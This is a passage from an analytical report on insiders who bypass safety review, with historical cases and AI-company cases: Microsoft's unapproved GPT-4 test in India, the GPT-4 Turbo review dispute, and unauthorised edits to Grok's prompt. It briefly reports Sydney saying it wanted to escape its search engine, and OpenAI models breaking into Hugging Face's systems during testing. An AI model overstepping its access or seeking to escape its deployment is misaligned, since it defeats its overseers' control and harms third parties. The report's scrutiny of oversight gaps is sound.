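In 2016, Halford ran a larger trial in a house on the Caribbean island of St Kitts, again without that oversight. *Illegal Herpes Vaccine Tested in Caribbean by Former SIU Professor* reports that twenty American and British participants flew in and signed consent forms acknowledging that he was disregarding FDA rules. If so, they knew more about the missing approval than Karp apparently did. But they had nobody independent to check the vaccine's safety or stop the trial if people fell ill. Some reported side effects, and Inside Higher Ed writes that Halford largely dismissed their complaints.

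Halford and his supporters presented the vaccine as promising, but a participant who improved after an injection might have improved anyway, because herpes outbreaks come and go and often become rarer over the years without treatment. A trial needs a comparison group and careful follow-up to separate the vaccine's effect from the natural course of the disease.

Halford died of cancer in June 2017, before the Illinois injections became public, so he never faced a penalty. The university received a tip about his work and found misconduct, but KFF Health News reports that it did not disclose either for months. That December, its ethics panel opened a full investigation and the medical school halted all herpes research, according to *University Under Fire For Off-The-Grid Herpes Vaccine Experiments*. The university admitted that Halford had broken its rules and the law but denied having known,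 Caribbean News Service reported. The FDA opened a criminal investigation, although it usually imposes administrative sanctions or bans people from future trials, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Launches Criminal Investigation Into Unauthorized Herpes Vaccine Research*.

If the university's account is true, Halford seems to have acted on his own in bypassing review for the hotel injections. His aim is less certain, since he may have wanted to treat people as well as gather evidence. The St Kitts trial is closer to a company skipping review, because Rational Vaccines, a firm he set up with a Hollywood film-maker, assisted with it.

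### Billy Mitchell and the Ostfriesland

Brigadier General Billy Mitchell of the US Army Air Service wanted to sink a battleship from the air to help make the case for an air force independent of the Army and the Navy. The Navy had acquired several German warships after the First World War and had to destroy them by August 1921. It planned to attack the ships with small bombs first and heavier ones later, sending inspectors aboard between attacks to learn what damage each type did.

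Mitchell objected to this plan at a conference on 10 May. According to the minutes, in the Navy Department Library's *The Naval Bombing Experiments* (1921), he asked to use bombs of any size. A naval officer replied that a 2,000-pound bomb dropped on a destroyer would sink it at once, and the experiment would lose its value. Mitchell also asked whether a bomb that fell beside a ship would count as a hit. The Navy's representative said a board would decide, but he thought an inspection should follow. At a second conference, on 18 May, Mitchell said everything was satisfactory.

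The main target was the battleship Ostfriesland, and what happened on 21 July is disputed. Air Force Magazine's *Billy Mitchell and the Battleships* (2008) takes Mitchell's side. In its version, the written agreement allowed the Army two direct hits with its 2,000-pound bombs. Just before take-off, Captain Alfred Johnson, the naval officer directing the air operations, changed the rules and told the Army to bring no more than three of the bombs. Mitchell sent all eight of his loaded aircraft anyway. He received no reply to his message that they would keep attacking until they had scored their two hits.

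Naval Gazing's *Billy Mitchell and the Ostfriesland Part 3*, a naval historian's blog post, favours the Navy. It says Mitchell's crews scored a hit with a smaller bomb and then ignored signals to stop for an inspection. Later that day, by this account, the Navy was to drop three of the big bombs and then the Army three, but Mitchell's message reached the control ship as his bombers arrived overhead, which left no time to argue.

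Mitchell had told his crews to aim for the water beside the Ostfriesland, where an explosion would crush the hull. They dropped seven 2,000-pound bombs, and none hit the ship. As Mitchell read the agreement, they could continue as long as there were no direct hits. The ship sank 22 minutes after the first of these bombs fell.

If the three-bomb limit really was new, Mitchell had some grounds for doubting it, because Johnson had said at the May conference that he could not change the weight of the bombs "or any of those details". But Mitchell could not reasonably treat silence from the control ship as approval, or claim to be waiting for two hits that he had told his pilots to avoid. The Army and Navy had approved the test itself, so he is best described as an insider who exceeded its limits, although there is some doubt about what those limits were.

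The bombing proved that aircraft could sink a battleship, but it did not show how they would fare against one in combat. Johnson (1921), in *The Naval Bombing Experiments*, quotes the observers' conclusion that the airplane was "a powerful weapon of offense", along with many reasons for caution. The Ostfriesland was at anchor, with no crew to contain the flooding and no guns firing back. The bombers flew low in good weather, along a line of destroyers marking the route. By the final attack, the ship was already leaking badly and sitting five feet low at the stern. The Navy never ran its planned test of armour-piercing bombs.

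Mitchell's changes put few people in danger, since the target was empty. The main exception was the inspectors. During the earlier test of the cruiser Frankfurt, Army bombers took off without authorisation and arrived short of fuel, and the inspectors had to leave the ship early, according to Naval Gazing (2019). The aircrews had accepted the general risks of military service, though they could not negotiate over an order. One officer drowned after a mid-air collision during bombing practice, but Johnson's *The Naval Bombing Experiments Off the Virginia Capes* does not link his death to a breach of the rules.

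Mitchell kept his post, but his superior, who could not control him, left. The Army court-martialled Mitchell in 1925 for his public attacks on military leaders, not for the bombing.

### Tex Johnston's barrel roll

In August 1955, Boeing was trying to sell airlines its first jet airliner, which became the 707. Boeing's president, Bill Allen, had invited industry executives to watch the prototype, known as the Dash 80, pass over a hydroplane race on Lake Washington in Seattle. According to Airwing Media, the plan was a simple flyover. The test pilot, Alvin "Tex" Johnston, instead rolled the aircraft twice.

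HeraldNet's *How does a Boeing test pilot sell airplanes?* explains that competitors had been saying the aircraft was unstable, and that Johnston knew customers would be watching. When Allen asked what he had been doing, Johnston said that he was "selling airplanes" and that the manoeuvre was perfectly safe. Allen told him not to do it again.

Johnston was probably right about the physics. A well-flown barrel roll puts little extra stress on an airframe, and he had the skill to fly one. The rolls were fairly good evidence against the rumour about instability. But an airline also needs to know how an aircraft copes with thousands of ordinary flights, equipment failures and less skilled pilots, and the executives could learn almost nothing about that from two rolls by Boeing's own test pilot.

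He also put other people at risk. The Museum of Flight's *Karl Martinez Dash-80 Barrel Roll Film* shows spectators in boats and the aircraft flying over the crowd before rolling. The spectators had come to see a boat race and had not agreed to an aerobatic display by a prototype airliner.

Johnston kept his job and faced no legal trouble, according to The Vintage News (2016). He entered the National Aviation Hall of Fame in 1993, according to Plane & Pilot's *Tex Johnston*, and people remember his time at Boeing for the rolls. The company seems to have admired him but not to have wanted other pilots to copy him. Before the Boeing 777's first flight in 1994, the company president's last instructions to the chief test pilot were "No rolls".

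### Does success vindicate the insider?

Mitchell's and Johnston's admirers can argue that cautious people stood in the way, and that the insider went ahead and turned out to be right. This argument has some merit, because when a reviewer rejects a system that later works well, the delay does harm. If the system is a medical device, patients may die.

A good result is weak evidence that the risk was small. A spectator who sees one safe landing can't tell whether the risk of a crash was 2% or 0.02%, and the engineer's single run for the director has the same limitation. Johnston's better argument is that he understood the manoeuvre before he flew it. He could have made that argument to Allen on the morning of the race, and it would have been just as good then.

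Cooley had much weaker grounds. Later artificial hearts vindicated his idea of a bridge to transplant, but the tests of the pump he had in 1969, in which seven calves died, were still not adequate evidence for it. DeBakey's team had already shown with the simpler pump that the approved route could work.

Mitchell has the best excuse of these insiders, because the Navy had a stake in the result. It had bombed one of its old battleships in 1920 and reported that aircraft were unlikely to destroy a modern one. According to Air Force Magazine, the Navy had dropped dummy bombs and then set off explosives where they landed, and had assumed an accuracy of 11% when the evidence pointed to about 40%. An insider facing a biased reviewer might never get a fair test, but Mitchell got his target ships openly. He complained to Congress and the press, members introduced two resolutions, and the Navy gave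 in. Exceeding the test's limits made the sinking more spectacular but prevented some of the inspections that would have shown both services how it happened.

An insider's success also doesn't settle whether other people should have been put at risk. If one of Johnston's rolls had gone wrong, spectators might have died for the sake of Boeing's sales campaign. The fact that the rolls went well doesn't show that the spectators were willing to take that chance.

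### Why the famous cases are mostly successes

Accident files over-represent harmful trials, while popular history tends to over-represent successful ones. Writers looking for a story about a rebel usually choose one who turned out to be right, and insiders who broke the rules for an idea that failed are mostly forgotten.

Survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted long enough to be seen, can make bypassing review look far more successful than it is. If 100 insiders bypass review and ten of them are backing an idea that eventually succeeds, the true success rate is 10%. But if writers retell five of those ten stories and only two of the other 90, then five of the seven famous cases, or about 71%, are vindications. An engineer who learned about bypassing review from the famous cases would badly overestimate the chance of being right.

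Retelling also simplifies the cases that survive. *This Army Pilot Proved Airplanes Could Sink Battleships and Predicted Pearl Harbor* (2025) acknowledges that Mitchell violated the Navy's rules, but treats the violation as a lesson well learned from an earlier, unsatisfactory test. Later events are less flattering to him. In 1924, the Navy tested explosives against the unfinished battleship Washington, which had modern protection. Naval Gazing reports that the ship stayed afloat for three days after charges equivalent to three 1,000-pound bombs and two torpedoes, with nobody aboard to control the damage. Aircraft sank many warships in the Second World War, but Johnson notes that Japan's successes against American ships came from dive bombers, torpedo aircraft and suicide attacks, not from high-altitude level bombers.

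An unsanctioned test can become a famous first even if the patient dies. The Smithsonian displays the pump implanted in Karp as the "Liotta-Cooley Artificial Heart", a name that Miller calls "both accurate and entirely wrong". Halford might have had a similar reputation if his vaccine had worked. Judging him by the result would be outcome bias, because the hotel rooms and the missing safety checks would have been the same either way.

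To estimate how often insiders who bypass review turn out to be right, a researcher would have to choose the cases before knowing how they ended. The researcher could take every breach that a group of hospitals' ethics boards recorded in a given year and follow each treatment for a decade. Even that sample would miss people like Halford, whose 2013 injections no board recorded.

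## Testimony and reporting on skipped reviews at AI companies

Halford left behind consent forms and participants who could describe what he had done to them, but a skipped review at an AI company leaves less evidence. The best-documented case is a test that Microsoft ran in India in late 2022. The public knows about it mostly from users' complaints, a former OpenAI employee, journalists and witnesses in a lawsuit about something else.

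### Microsoft's test in India

While developing a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot in late 2022, Microsoft tested the chatbot on users in India. The test used an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The DSB, the two companies' joint review board, had not approved the test.

Microsoft said in an October 2023 statement that "downstream deployment" could trigger a DSB review. Letting members of the public use GPT-4 in a search engine seems to qualify, even if only a few people took part. But Microsoft wrote the statement about a year after the test, so the rule in force in 2022 may have been looser. Microsoft also said in the statement that GPT-4 had gone through the DSB's process, which can be true even though the India test came first.

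Futurism's *Beta Busted* reports that people trying the chatbot during the test were complaining about it on Microsoft's public question-and-answer forum by late November 2022, more than two months before its launch in the West. The complaints described behaviour similar to what made the front page of the New York Times in February 2023, when the chatbot told columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. Fortune (2023) describes a user in India whom the chatbot had unsettled months before Roose's conversation.

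These complaints are good evidence that a test took place and that the chatbot behaved badly in it, but they can't show which model was running, because users see only the replies. In early 2023, a Microsoft spokesperson told Futurism that Sydney was "an old code name for a chat feature based on earlier models", which the company had begun testing more than a year before. GPT-4 was probably not available that early, since OpenAI's staff started using it only about six months before its March 2023 launch. Sydney may well have started on other models and moved to GPT-4 by November 2022. The phrase "earlier models" could cover both.

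Semafor criticised Microsoft for not revealing at first that it had tested the chatbot in India, or what it had learned there. Microsoft's published principles for responsible AI include transparency.

### Microsoft's denial and reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who joined OpenAI's governance division in 2022 and quit in April 2024, made the missing approval public in June 2024. He told the New York Times, in an article republished by NZ Herald, that some OpenAI employees believed the version of Bing in India contained GPT-4. He said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the DSB's approval. By his account, the DSB found out from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

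Kokotajlo was passing on what colleagues had told him, so the accuracy of his account depended on theirs. He had refused to sign OpenAI's exit paperwork, which barred departing staff from criticising the company, and was prepared to lose about $1.7 million in equity, most of what he owned. This is strong evidence that he was sincere, but he could still have been repeating a rumour he believed.

Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied the story, saying that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned readers not to expect dramatic allegations, because Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article was about Bing and Microsoft had denied it. That was a fair reading of the evidence available that week.

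On 8 August 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the company's treatment of whistleblowers. They said that Microsoft had reversed course and admitted using an early version of GPT-4 in India before it had safety approval (Warren and Trahan, 2024). Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* dates the admission to after a New Yorker investigation in April 2026, but the letter shows that Microsoft had made it at least 20 months earlier.

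The admission is the best evidence in the case, because Microsoft had nothing to gain from making it. The company's reason for first denying the test is unclear. Shaw may have had bad information, or someone may have hoped the story would go away. Even the innocent explanation is worrying, because a company that can't quickly work out which model it showed to the public 18 months earlier will struggle to check whether that model had approval.

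In the newspaper's paraphrase, Shaw also said that "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved Microsoft's first release of technology based on GPT-4, in early 2023. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's earlier statement that the DSB's processes dated from 2021. Perhaps the process existed before the board had its final name or membership. An employee who wanted to follow the rules in 2022 might have had trouble finding out whom to ask.

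In a letter sent three years after the two companies set up the DSB, Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI to list every time its products had bypassed safety protocols. They also asked what capability threshold triggered a DSB review, who could veto a release, and who could overrule the veto.

### How OpenAI's directors heard about it

OpenAI's board of directors, which was separate from the DSB, oversaw the whole company. It fired Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid, and he returned within days. The directors' complaints about him have kept the India test in the news.

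The fullest published account of how OpenAI's directors learned of the test is the New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who conducted more than 100 interviews and obtained internal documents. The blogger thezvi quotes the relevant passage in *OpenAI #16*. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning that Microsoft had released the chatbot in India before completing a required safety review. As one director, Tasha McCauley, was leaving the meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the breach "was kind of completely ignored".

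Another director, Helen Toner, had a related complaint. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. If OpenAI waited for approval before releasing the other two, it did not skip a review. But directors who believe that a product has passed its review have no reason to ask about it. According to Silicon UK, Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions".

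It is less clear what Altman knew about the test in India when he briefed the directors. Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker article says both that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test and that OpenAI's leaders did not hear about it at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from more junior staff. The summary may also have confused a warning about the test with one about the Bing launch. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* recounts a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of launching a GPT-4 chatbot in Bing, which is different from refusing permission for a test.

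If Altman didn't know about the test, he can hardly be blamed for leaving it out of his briefing. But it would be odd for the chief executive not to know about a breach at OpenAI's most important partner when an employee in the corridor did.

### Whether the India test was a bypass

The test lacked authority, since Microsoft admits that it went ahead before approval. Microsoft helped create the DSB, so the company as a whole knew that the review existed. But the published accounts don't identify who ordered the test or what that person thought the rule covered. A product manager could have believed that a limited trial was not a release.

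The aim of the India test is even less certain. Microsoft said that lessons from testing Sydney had helped inform its work on the new Bing, which sounds like ordinary product development rather than an attempt to convince a doubter that GPT-4 was ready. Kokotajlo described the trial as Microsoft's, not as the work of a rogue employee. The test is therefore a case of a partner skipping a joint review, but a fairly weak example of a trial meant to prove capability.

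A review might not have changed much. According to Shaw, reviewers approved the early 2023 release that led to Roose's conversation with Sydney. People who approved the full launch would probably have approved a small trial of the same chatbot.

The India test exposed the chatbot's strange behaviour two months before the launch, so Microsoft's defenders could also reasonably argue that it served its purpose. But a warning helps only if it reaches someone prepared to act on it. An approved trial would at least have given the DSB a reason to ask for the results, whereas by Kokotajlo's account the board learned of the problems indirectly.

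Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave a more measured criticism in court in May 2026. According to TechCrunch, she said that the model itself posed no huge risk but that the precedent mattered. She was probably right about the risk, because an early version of GPT-4 in a search engine could do little worse than have a few rude or disturbing conversations. Thezvi argues that the test had permanent effects because it put the idea of Sydney into the data companies use to train later models. But most of what people wrote about Sydney followed the public launch, so little of that effect is due to the India test.

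Her argument about precedent is stronger. Microsoft skipped the review and, if Kokotajlo is right, the DSB let the product go ahead anyway. Anyone at either company who noticed could conclude that the review was optional. Companies now send far more dangerous models through such reviews than they did in 2022, and a habit of skipping them is hard to reverse once the stakes rise.

Reviewing every small trial could make the board slow and teach busy engineers to avoid it. The DSB could have prevented this by exempting small trials in advance, with a limit on the number of users. The reviewers would then have decided which trials were too minor to need review, a decision Microsoft in effect made for itself in India.

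### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

Campbell was a witness in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought in 2024. Musk accused OpenAI, Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026 and produced sworn evidence about a second review.

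On 6 May, the court played a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer. She testified that Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that when a lawyer asked Murati whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

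Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer. She found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath that CEO Sam Altman* (2026). The news site AI Directory adds that she made sure the model went through the deployment safety board (DSB) anyway.

The jury also heard a different version from Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo. He asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was right to separate the decision from its result. But his answer to a hypothetical question did not confirm the facts in it. Schizer had no knowledge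 of his own about the model, and Musk's side had paid him at least $300,000.

Murati and Molo were probably talking about the same model. If so, and if AI Directory has reported Murati correctly, the DSB did review the model and Molo's version is wrong on the most important point. Murati was in a position to know, so her account should carry more weight than a lawyer's assumption, though the DSB's own records would be better evidence.

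Murati's testimony is limited as evidence against Altman because she knows only indirectly what the lawyers had told him before he spoke to her. He might have misunderstood a conversation with a lawyer or taken a tentative view as a firm one, although several headlines said that he lied. Murati clearly doubted that he had made an honest mistake. She also testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

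Murati now runs a competing AI company, which gives her some reason to want OpenAI to look bad. But she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to justify firing him. She would probably have left that out if she only wanted to damage him.

Altman testified on 12 May. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he rebutted testimony disparaging his leadership. According to Axios, Musk's lawyers attacked his credibility in cross-examination, citing Murati, Toner and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. Altman's general defence of his honesty conflicts with Murati's account of him, but it does not establish what he told her about this model or what he had heard from Kwon.

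If the model did go through the DSB, there was at most an attempt at an unsanctioned release, which failed because Murati checked with a lawyer. If she had taken Altman's word that the model was exempt, she would have skipped the review by mistake. The supposed exemption also came from the wrong people. Lawyers can advise on whether a policy requires a review, but not on whether a model is safe, and the DSB was the natural body to decide which models it didn't need to review. A rule that only the DSB could grant exemptions, in writing, would have made it much harder to skip a required review by accident or on purpose.

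### What the jury decided

The jury found for OpenAI in the case, which was about whether its leaders had broken the terms on which Musk gave money to a charity. Molo told the jurors that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, created by Musk's $38 million in donations, by becoming a for-profit business, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Skipped safety reviews came up because they bore on whether OpenAI had neglected its mission and whether Altman was believable.

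The jurors could find for OpenAI without deciding whether Altman had misled Murati or whether Microsoft should have waited for the DSB. A defendant can also win for reasons unrelated to the disputed events, such as the claim being filed too late. So the verdict does not clear Altman of Murati's allegation, and Microsoft's admission about India still stands. The Karps' lawsuit also did not settle whether Cooley had needed Baylor's permission.

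The testimony is still useful because witnesses spoke under oath and faced hostile questions from lawyers, unlike the sources of most of what the public hears about AI companies. But the lawyers chose episodes that would help them win, so those episodes may not be representative of OpenAI's reviews.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

Musk's AI company, xAI, has twice blamed insiders for changing the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, without permission. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation.

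In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, wrote on X that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that the company had reversed it. On 14 May 2025, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that day to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic, and had bypassed the company's review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

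If xAI's account is accurate, an insider misused legitimate access both times. In May, the person got around a review and so must have known about it. The February case is less clear, because the employee didn't ask for permission but may not have been required to. Both changes seem to have been meant to control what Grok told people about politics. Neither was an unsanctioned trial, because nobody was trying to show that Grok could do something or was ready for some use.

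The Grok changes show that an insider faced few barriers. Someone who could rewrite a public chatbot's instructions in the middle of the night could presumably also have switched on an unfinished feature to prove it worked. Requiring a second person's approval would have blocked both actions, whatever the motive.

There is reason to be careful with xAI's explanation, because a company just embarrassed by its product would much rather blame one employee than its own managers. xAI did not publicly name the person behind the May change. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether a manager asked for either edit, which would mean that the company skipped its own review.

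### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In 2021, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, began testing LaMDA, a chatbot system that Google had not released, for discriminatory or hateful language. He came to believe that it was sentient and wanted to prove it. He put his case to Google's executives in the spring of 2022, and they rejected it. In June, after Google had placed him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules, he published transcripts of conversations that he and a collaborator had held with LaMDA. Google fired him the following month and called his claims wholly unfounded.

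Talking to LaMDA was Lemoine's job, so the testing was approved, but he did not have permission to publish. He was claiming that LaMDA had feelings, not that it was ready for release or good at a task. If true, his claim would be a reason to treat LaMDA differently and perhaps not to sell it. His case is closer to whistleblowing than to an unsanctioned trial, although most experts thought he was mistaken about what he had found.

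Lemoine's evidence had the same weakness as a staged demonstration. He had assembled the published interview from several sessions and edited his own side of it for readability. He also asked leading questions. Early on, he told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. LaMDA agreed. A language model trained to continue a conversation sensibly will often go along with a premise like that, so the answer was poor evidence either way. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had reached Lemoine's conclusion. A fair test would have included neutral questions and an equally warm question about whether LaMDA was not sentient, to see whether it agreed with that too.

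### Why silence about individual trials is weak evidence

None of these episodes involved a lone employee at an AI lab secretly running a model to prove that it was ready, as the engineer in the hypothetical case did. Microsoft skipped a joint review as a company. The GPT-4 Turbo dispute is about what a chief executive told a colleague. The Grok insiders had a different aim, and Lemoine broke rules about publishing, not testing.

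Engineers at AI labs may run such trials more often than public reporting suggests. The missing approval in India took about a year and a half to reach a newspaper, even though members of the public had used the chatbot and complained about it on an open forum. The story also depended on a former employee who was willing to give up most of his wealth, and Microsoft still denied it at first. When an engineer runs a model for a director, there are no outside users to complain. The two of them may be the only people who know, and they might not report it, since the engineer broke a rule and the director liked the demonstration.

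Colleagues who find out also have reasons to keep quiet. In a June 2024 open letter, Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of AI companies complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies. Safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 said their dismissal would make others afraid to speak up, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

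Companies sometimes disclose embarrassing events, as OpenAI did after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during approved internal testing in 2026. But Hugging Face was a victim and could have made the incident public itself. A lab faces no such pressure to disclose a private demonstration that harms nobody.

A lack of public reports is weak evidence that individuals rarely run unsanctioned trials. Suppose each such trial has a 2% chance of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that the public had heard of none of them would be about 67% after 20 trials and about 13% after 100. Nobody knows the real figure. An estimate of 2% may be too low for trials that cause visible harm, and it could easily be too high for quiet runs that go well.

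## Surveys and experiments on employees who work around approval

Employees who would never talk to a newspaper may still describe an unapproved project in an anonymous survey. Management researchers have studied such projects since the 1960s, mostly in the research and development (R&D) departments of ordinary companies. They use the term bootlegging for work that employees do without approval and hide from senior managers, intending to benefit the firm. Creative deviance is a narrower term for ignoring a manager's order to stop working on a new idea. An engineer's unapproved demonstration of a system is closer to bootlegging if the reviewers are still deciding, and to creative deviance if they have already refused.

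### Hidden projects at Neptune

Criscuolo, Salter and Ter Wal (2014), in *Going Underground*, studied a large technology company under the pseudonym Neptune. Neptune gave its researchers no free time for their own projects, and managers audited how they spent their hours. After interviewing 35 researchers and managers, the team surveyed all 600 senior scientists and engineers on Neptune's technical career track in 2010. Of the 408 replies, 238 were complete enough to analyse.

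One engineer said in an interview that a hidden project could be worth the risk because having data "changes the whole power balance" with a senior manager. Managers had told the engineer and a colleague that consumers would hate a product they were proposing. The two made the product by hand and gave it to people nearby. When the managers rejected the idea again, the two replied that nine of the ten people who had tried it thought it was fantastic.

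The hypothetical engineer's run for the director has the same purpose. Nine of the ten testers liked the product, which is good evidence that the managers were wrong about everyone hating it but weak evidence about a whole market. The engineers picked the testers themselves, and even in a random sample of ten, the true share who liked the product could plausibly have been as low as 56%.

To measure bootlegging, Criscuolo and colleagues asked survey respondents how far they agreed, on a seven-point scale, with statements about running pet projects and making time for unofficial ones. They also asked what share of a typical week respondents spent on unofficial projects, both at the time and three years earlier. The average for 2007 was 14%, or between five and six hours of a 40-hour week. The researchers kept the wording mild because their interviewees feared punishment. This was probably necessary,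 but none of the statements specified that the work was secret or forbidden, so some respondents may have been describing harmless tinkering that their line manager knew about.

The researchers compared the answers with each person's annual innovation rating, which a committee of managers assigned and which affected pay and promotion. About 24% of the sample had the top rating. Raising the share of time spent on unofficial projects in 2007 from 14% to 23% increased the chance of a top rating in 2010 by 17%. A comparable increase on the agreement scale raised that chance by 6%.

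Employees gained from bootlegging only in some parts of the company. In units with few top-rated people, extra time on unofficial projects made no difference to a person's rating. Bootlegging also helped only those whose colleagues did a lot of it. The researchers suggest that successful units can spare resources for side projects, and that fellow bootleggers know how to bring a hidden idea back into the official system.

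Partway through the study, Neptune introduced stricter selection of early-stage ideas. The average time spent on unofficial projects fell, but some people spent more time on them, and these people were slightly less likely to get a top rating. Their work may have drifted from what the company wanted, as the researchers argue. But managers awarded the ratings, and may also have marked people down for resisting the new system.

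Bootlegging may not have caused the better ratings, since ambitious people might both start side projects and impress managers. The researchers also tested whether good ratings gave people the freedom to bootleg. Ratings in 2008 and 2009 did not predict bootlegging in 2010, which counts against that explanation. However, the 2007 figures came from people's memories in 2010, and someone who had just earned a top rating might remember bootlegging more than they did. The survey also covered a single firm, and the researchers had to drop 170 respondents because of missing answers. If the heaviest bootleggers skipped the awkward questions, the analysis excluded them.

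*Bootlegging and Individual Innovation Performance* (Huang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) found that bootlegging improved individual performance overall. Consistent with earlier research on who benefits, the people who gained were those with high creativity and high status. An established engineer may therefore have more to gain from an unapproved demonstration than a newcomer. Google, for example, kept Levandowski in his role after the Camry crash.

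### Encouraging ideas without funding them

Mainemelis (2010) argues in *Stealing Fire* that companies produce creative deviance by encouraging more ideas than they can afford to develop. He calls this shortage structural strain, a term from the sociologist Robert Merton. If a company's staff propose 100 ideas a year and it has money to develop ten, it must tell the people behind the other 90 to stop. If a creativity campaign then doubles the number of proposals but the budget stays the same, the company must turn down 190.

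Many of these people have spent months on their ideas by the time they are refused approval. Mainemelis expects more disobedience where employees have more freedom, because they have had longer to become attached to an idea and can get equipment more easily. In *Disobeying the Leader*, Shukla, Bennett and colleagues similarly propose that people are more likely to defy an order to stop when they feel the idea belongs to them. In an interview for Wärtsilä's *How innovation and creativity increase business productivity*, Mainemelis said that encouraging creativity and then refusing employees time or money was like "dangling a carrot for a kid".

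An AI lab could create the same strain, without refusing anyone money, by urging researchers to build new things while employing too few reviewers. Finished systems would then wait for review, as the hypothetical engineer's did for six weeks. If Mainemelis is right, hiring more reviewers might prevent some unsanctioned trials.

A company can deter disobedience by punishing it quickly, severely and every time. Mainemelis thinks companies that value creativity above obedience will avoid this for fear of discouraging new ideas, and will instead punish some violations and overlook or reward others. This lets the company adopt the product if the project works and blame the employee if it fails.

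The theory is plausible, but Mainemelis supports it with examples rather than data. The five cases he opens with, which include *The Godfather* and a tape-cutting machine at 3M, were all successes, so they share the survivorship bias of the famous stories about Mitchell and Johnston. In another of the five, Shuji Nakamura ignored written orders to stop and caused several explosions in his laboratory while inventing bright LED lighting at the Japanese company Nichia. He later won a Nobel Prize. If one of the explosions had killed a colleague, management researchers would probably be using the case as a warning.

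Other researchers have studied which management practices make bootlegging more or less common. Globocnik and Salomo (2015), in *Do formal management practices impact the emergence of bootlegging behavior?*, describe employees who gather their own resources until an idea is clear enough for managers to make an informed decision. Globocnik (2022), in *Individual and Contextual Factors Affecting Employees' Inclination to Bootlegging*, reviews the quantitative studies and concludes that formal controls, social controls, confidence in one's own abilities and appetite for risk all affect employees' inclination to bootleg.

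*"Lubricant" or "Stumbling Block"?*, a study of R&D teams, found that creative deviance, a form of disobedience, was most common under moderately authoritarian leaders and rarer under very lenient or very controlling ones. The article recommends authoritarian leadership to promote innovation, which treats the extra disobedience as a benefit. A lab worried about unsanctioned trials has reason to draw nearly the opposite lesson, since a modest increase in control might irritate researchers without stopping them.

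Experiments can separate causes better than surveys can. In 2006, the management researcher Elizabeth Morrison published experiments on what she called pro-social rule breaking, or deliberately breaking a company's rule to help the company or people such as its customers. Participants read about a workplace situation and indicated how likely they would be to break the rule. They were more willing when the job gave them more autonomy and when co-workers were also breaking rules, and people who liked taking risks were more willing in general. An imagined violation has no consequences, so the experiments are better evidence of what makes people more willing to break a rule than of how many would do it. *Prosocial rule-breaking* (2023), a later systematic review of the field, covers 37 studies.

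### Chuck House's Medal of Defiance

Chuck House, an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, was developing a large electrostatic display screen when a market study produced discouraging results. He disobeyed an order to stop the project and later a second order from David Packard, the company's co-founder. Mainemelis writes that the displays eventually went into more than half of Hewlett-Packard's instruments. The company gave House a "Medal of Defiance". According to the citation, surveys had put the worldwide market at no more than 50 displays, and the company had since shipped 17,769.

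The medal's citation praised House for defying the market studies but left out the orders he had disobeyed. Mainemelis interprets this as a way to celebrate the result without formally permitting disobedience. Colleagues who knew the full story could easily conclude instead that the company would forgive an engineer for ignoring its co-founder if the product sold. Anyone thinking of copying House would need to weigh the chance of a reward against the chance and consequences of failure, but could learn nothing from the medal about engineers who had defied an order and failed.

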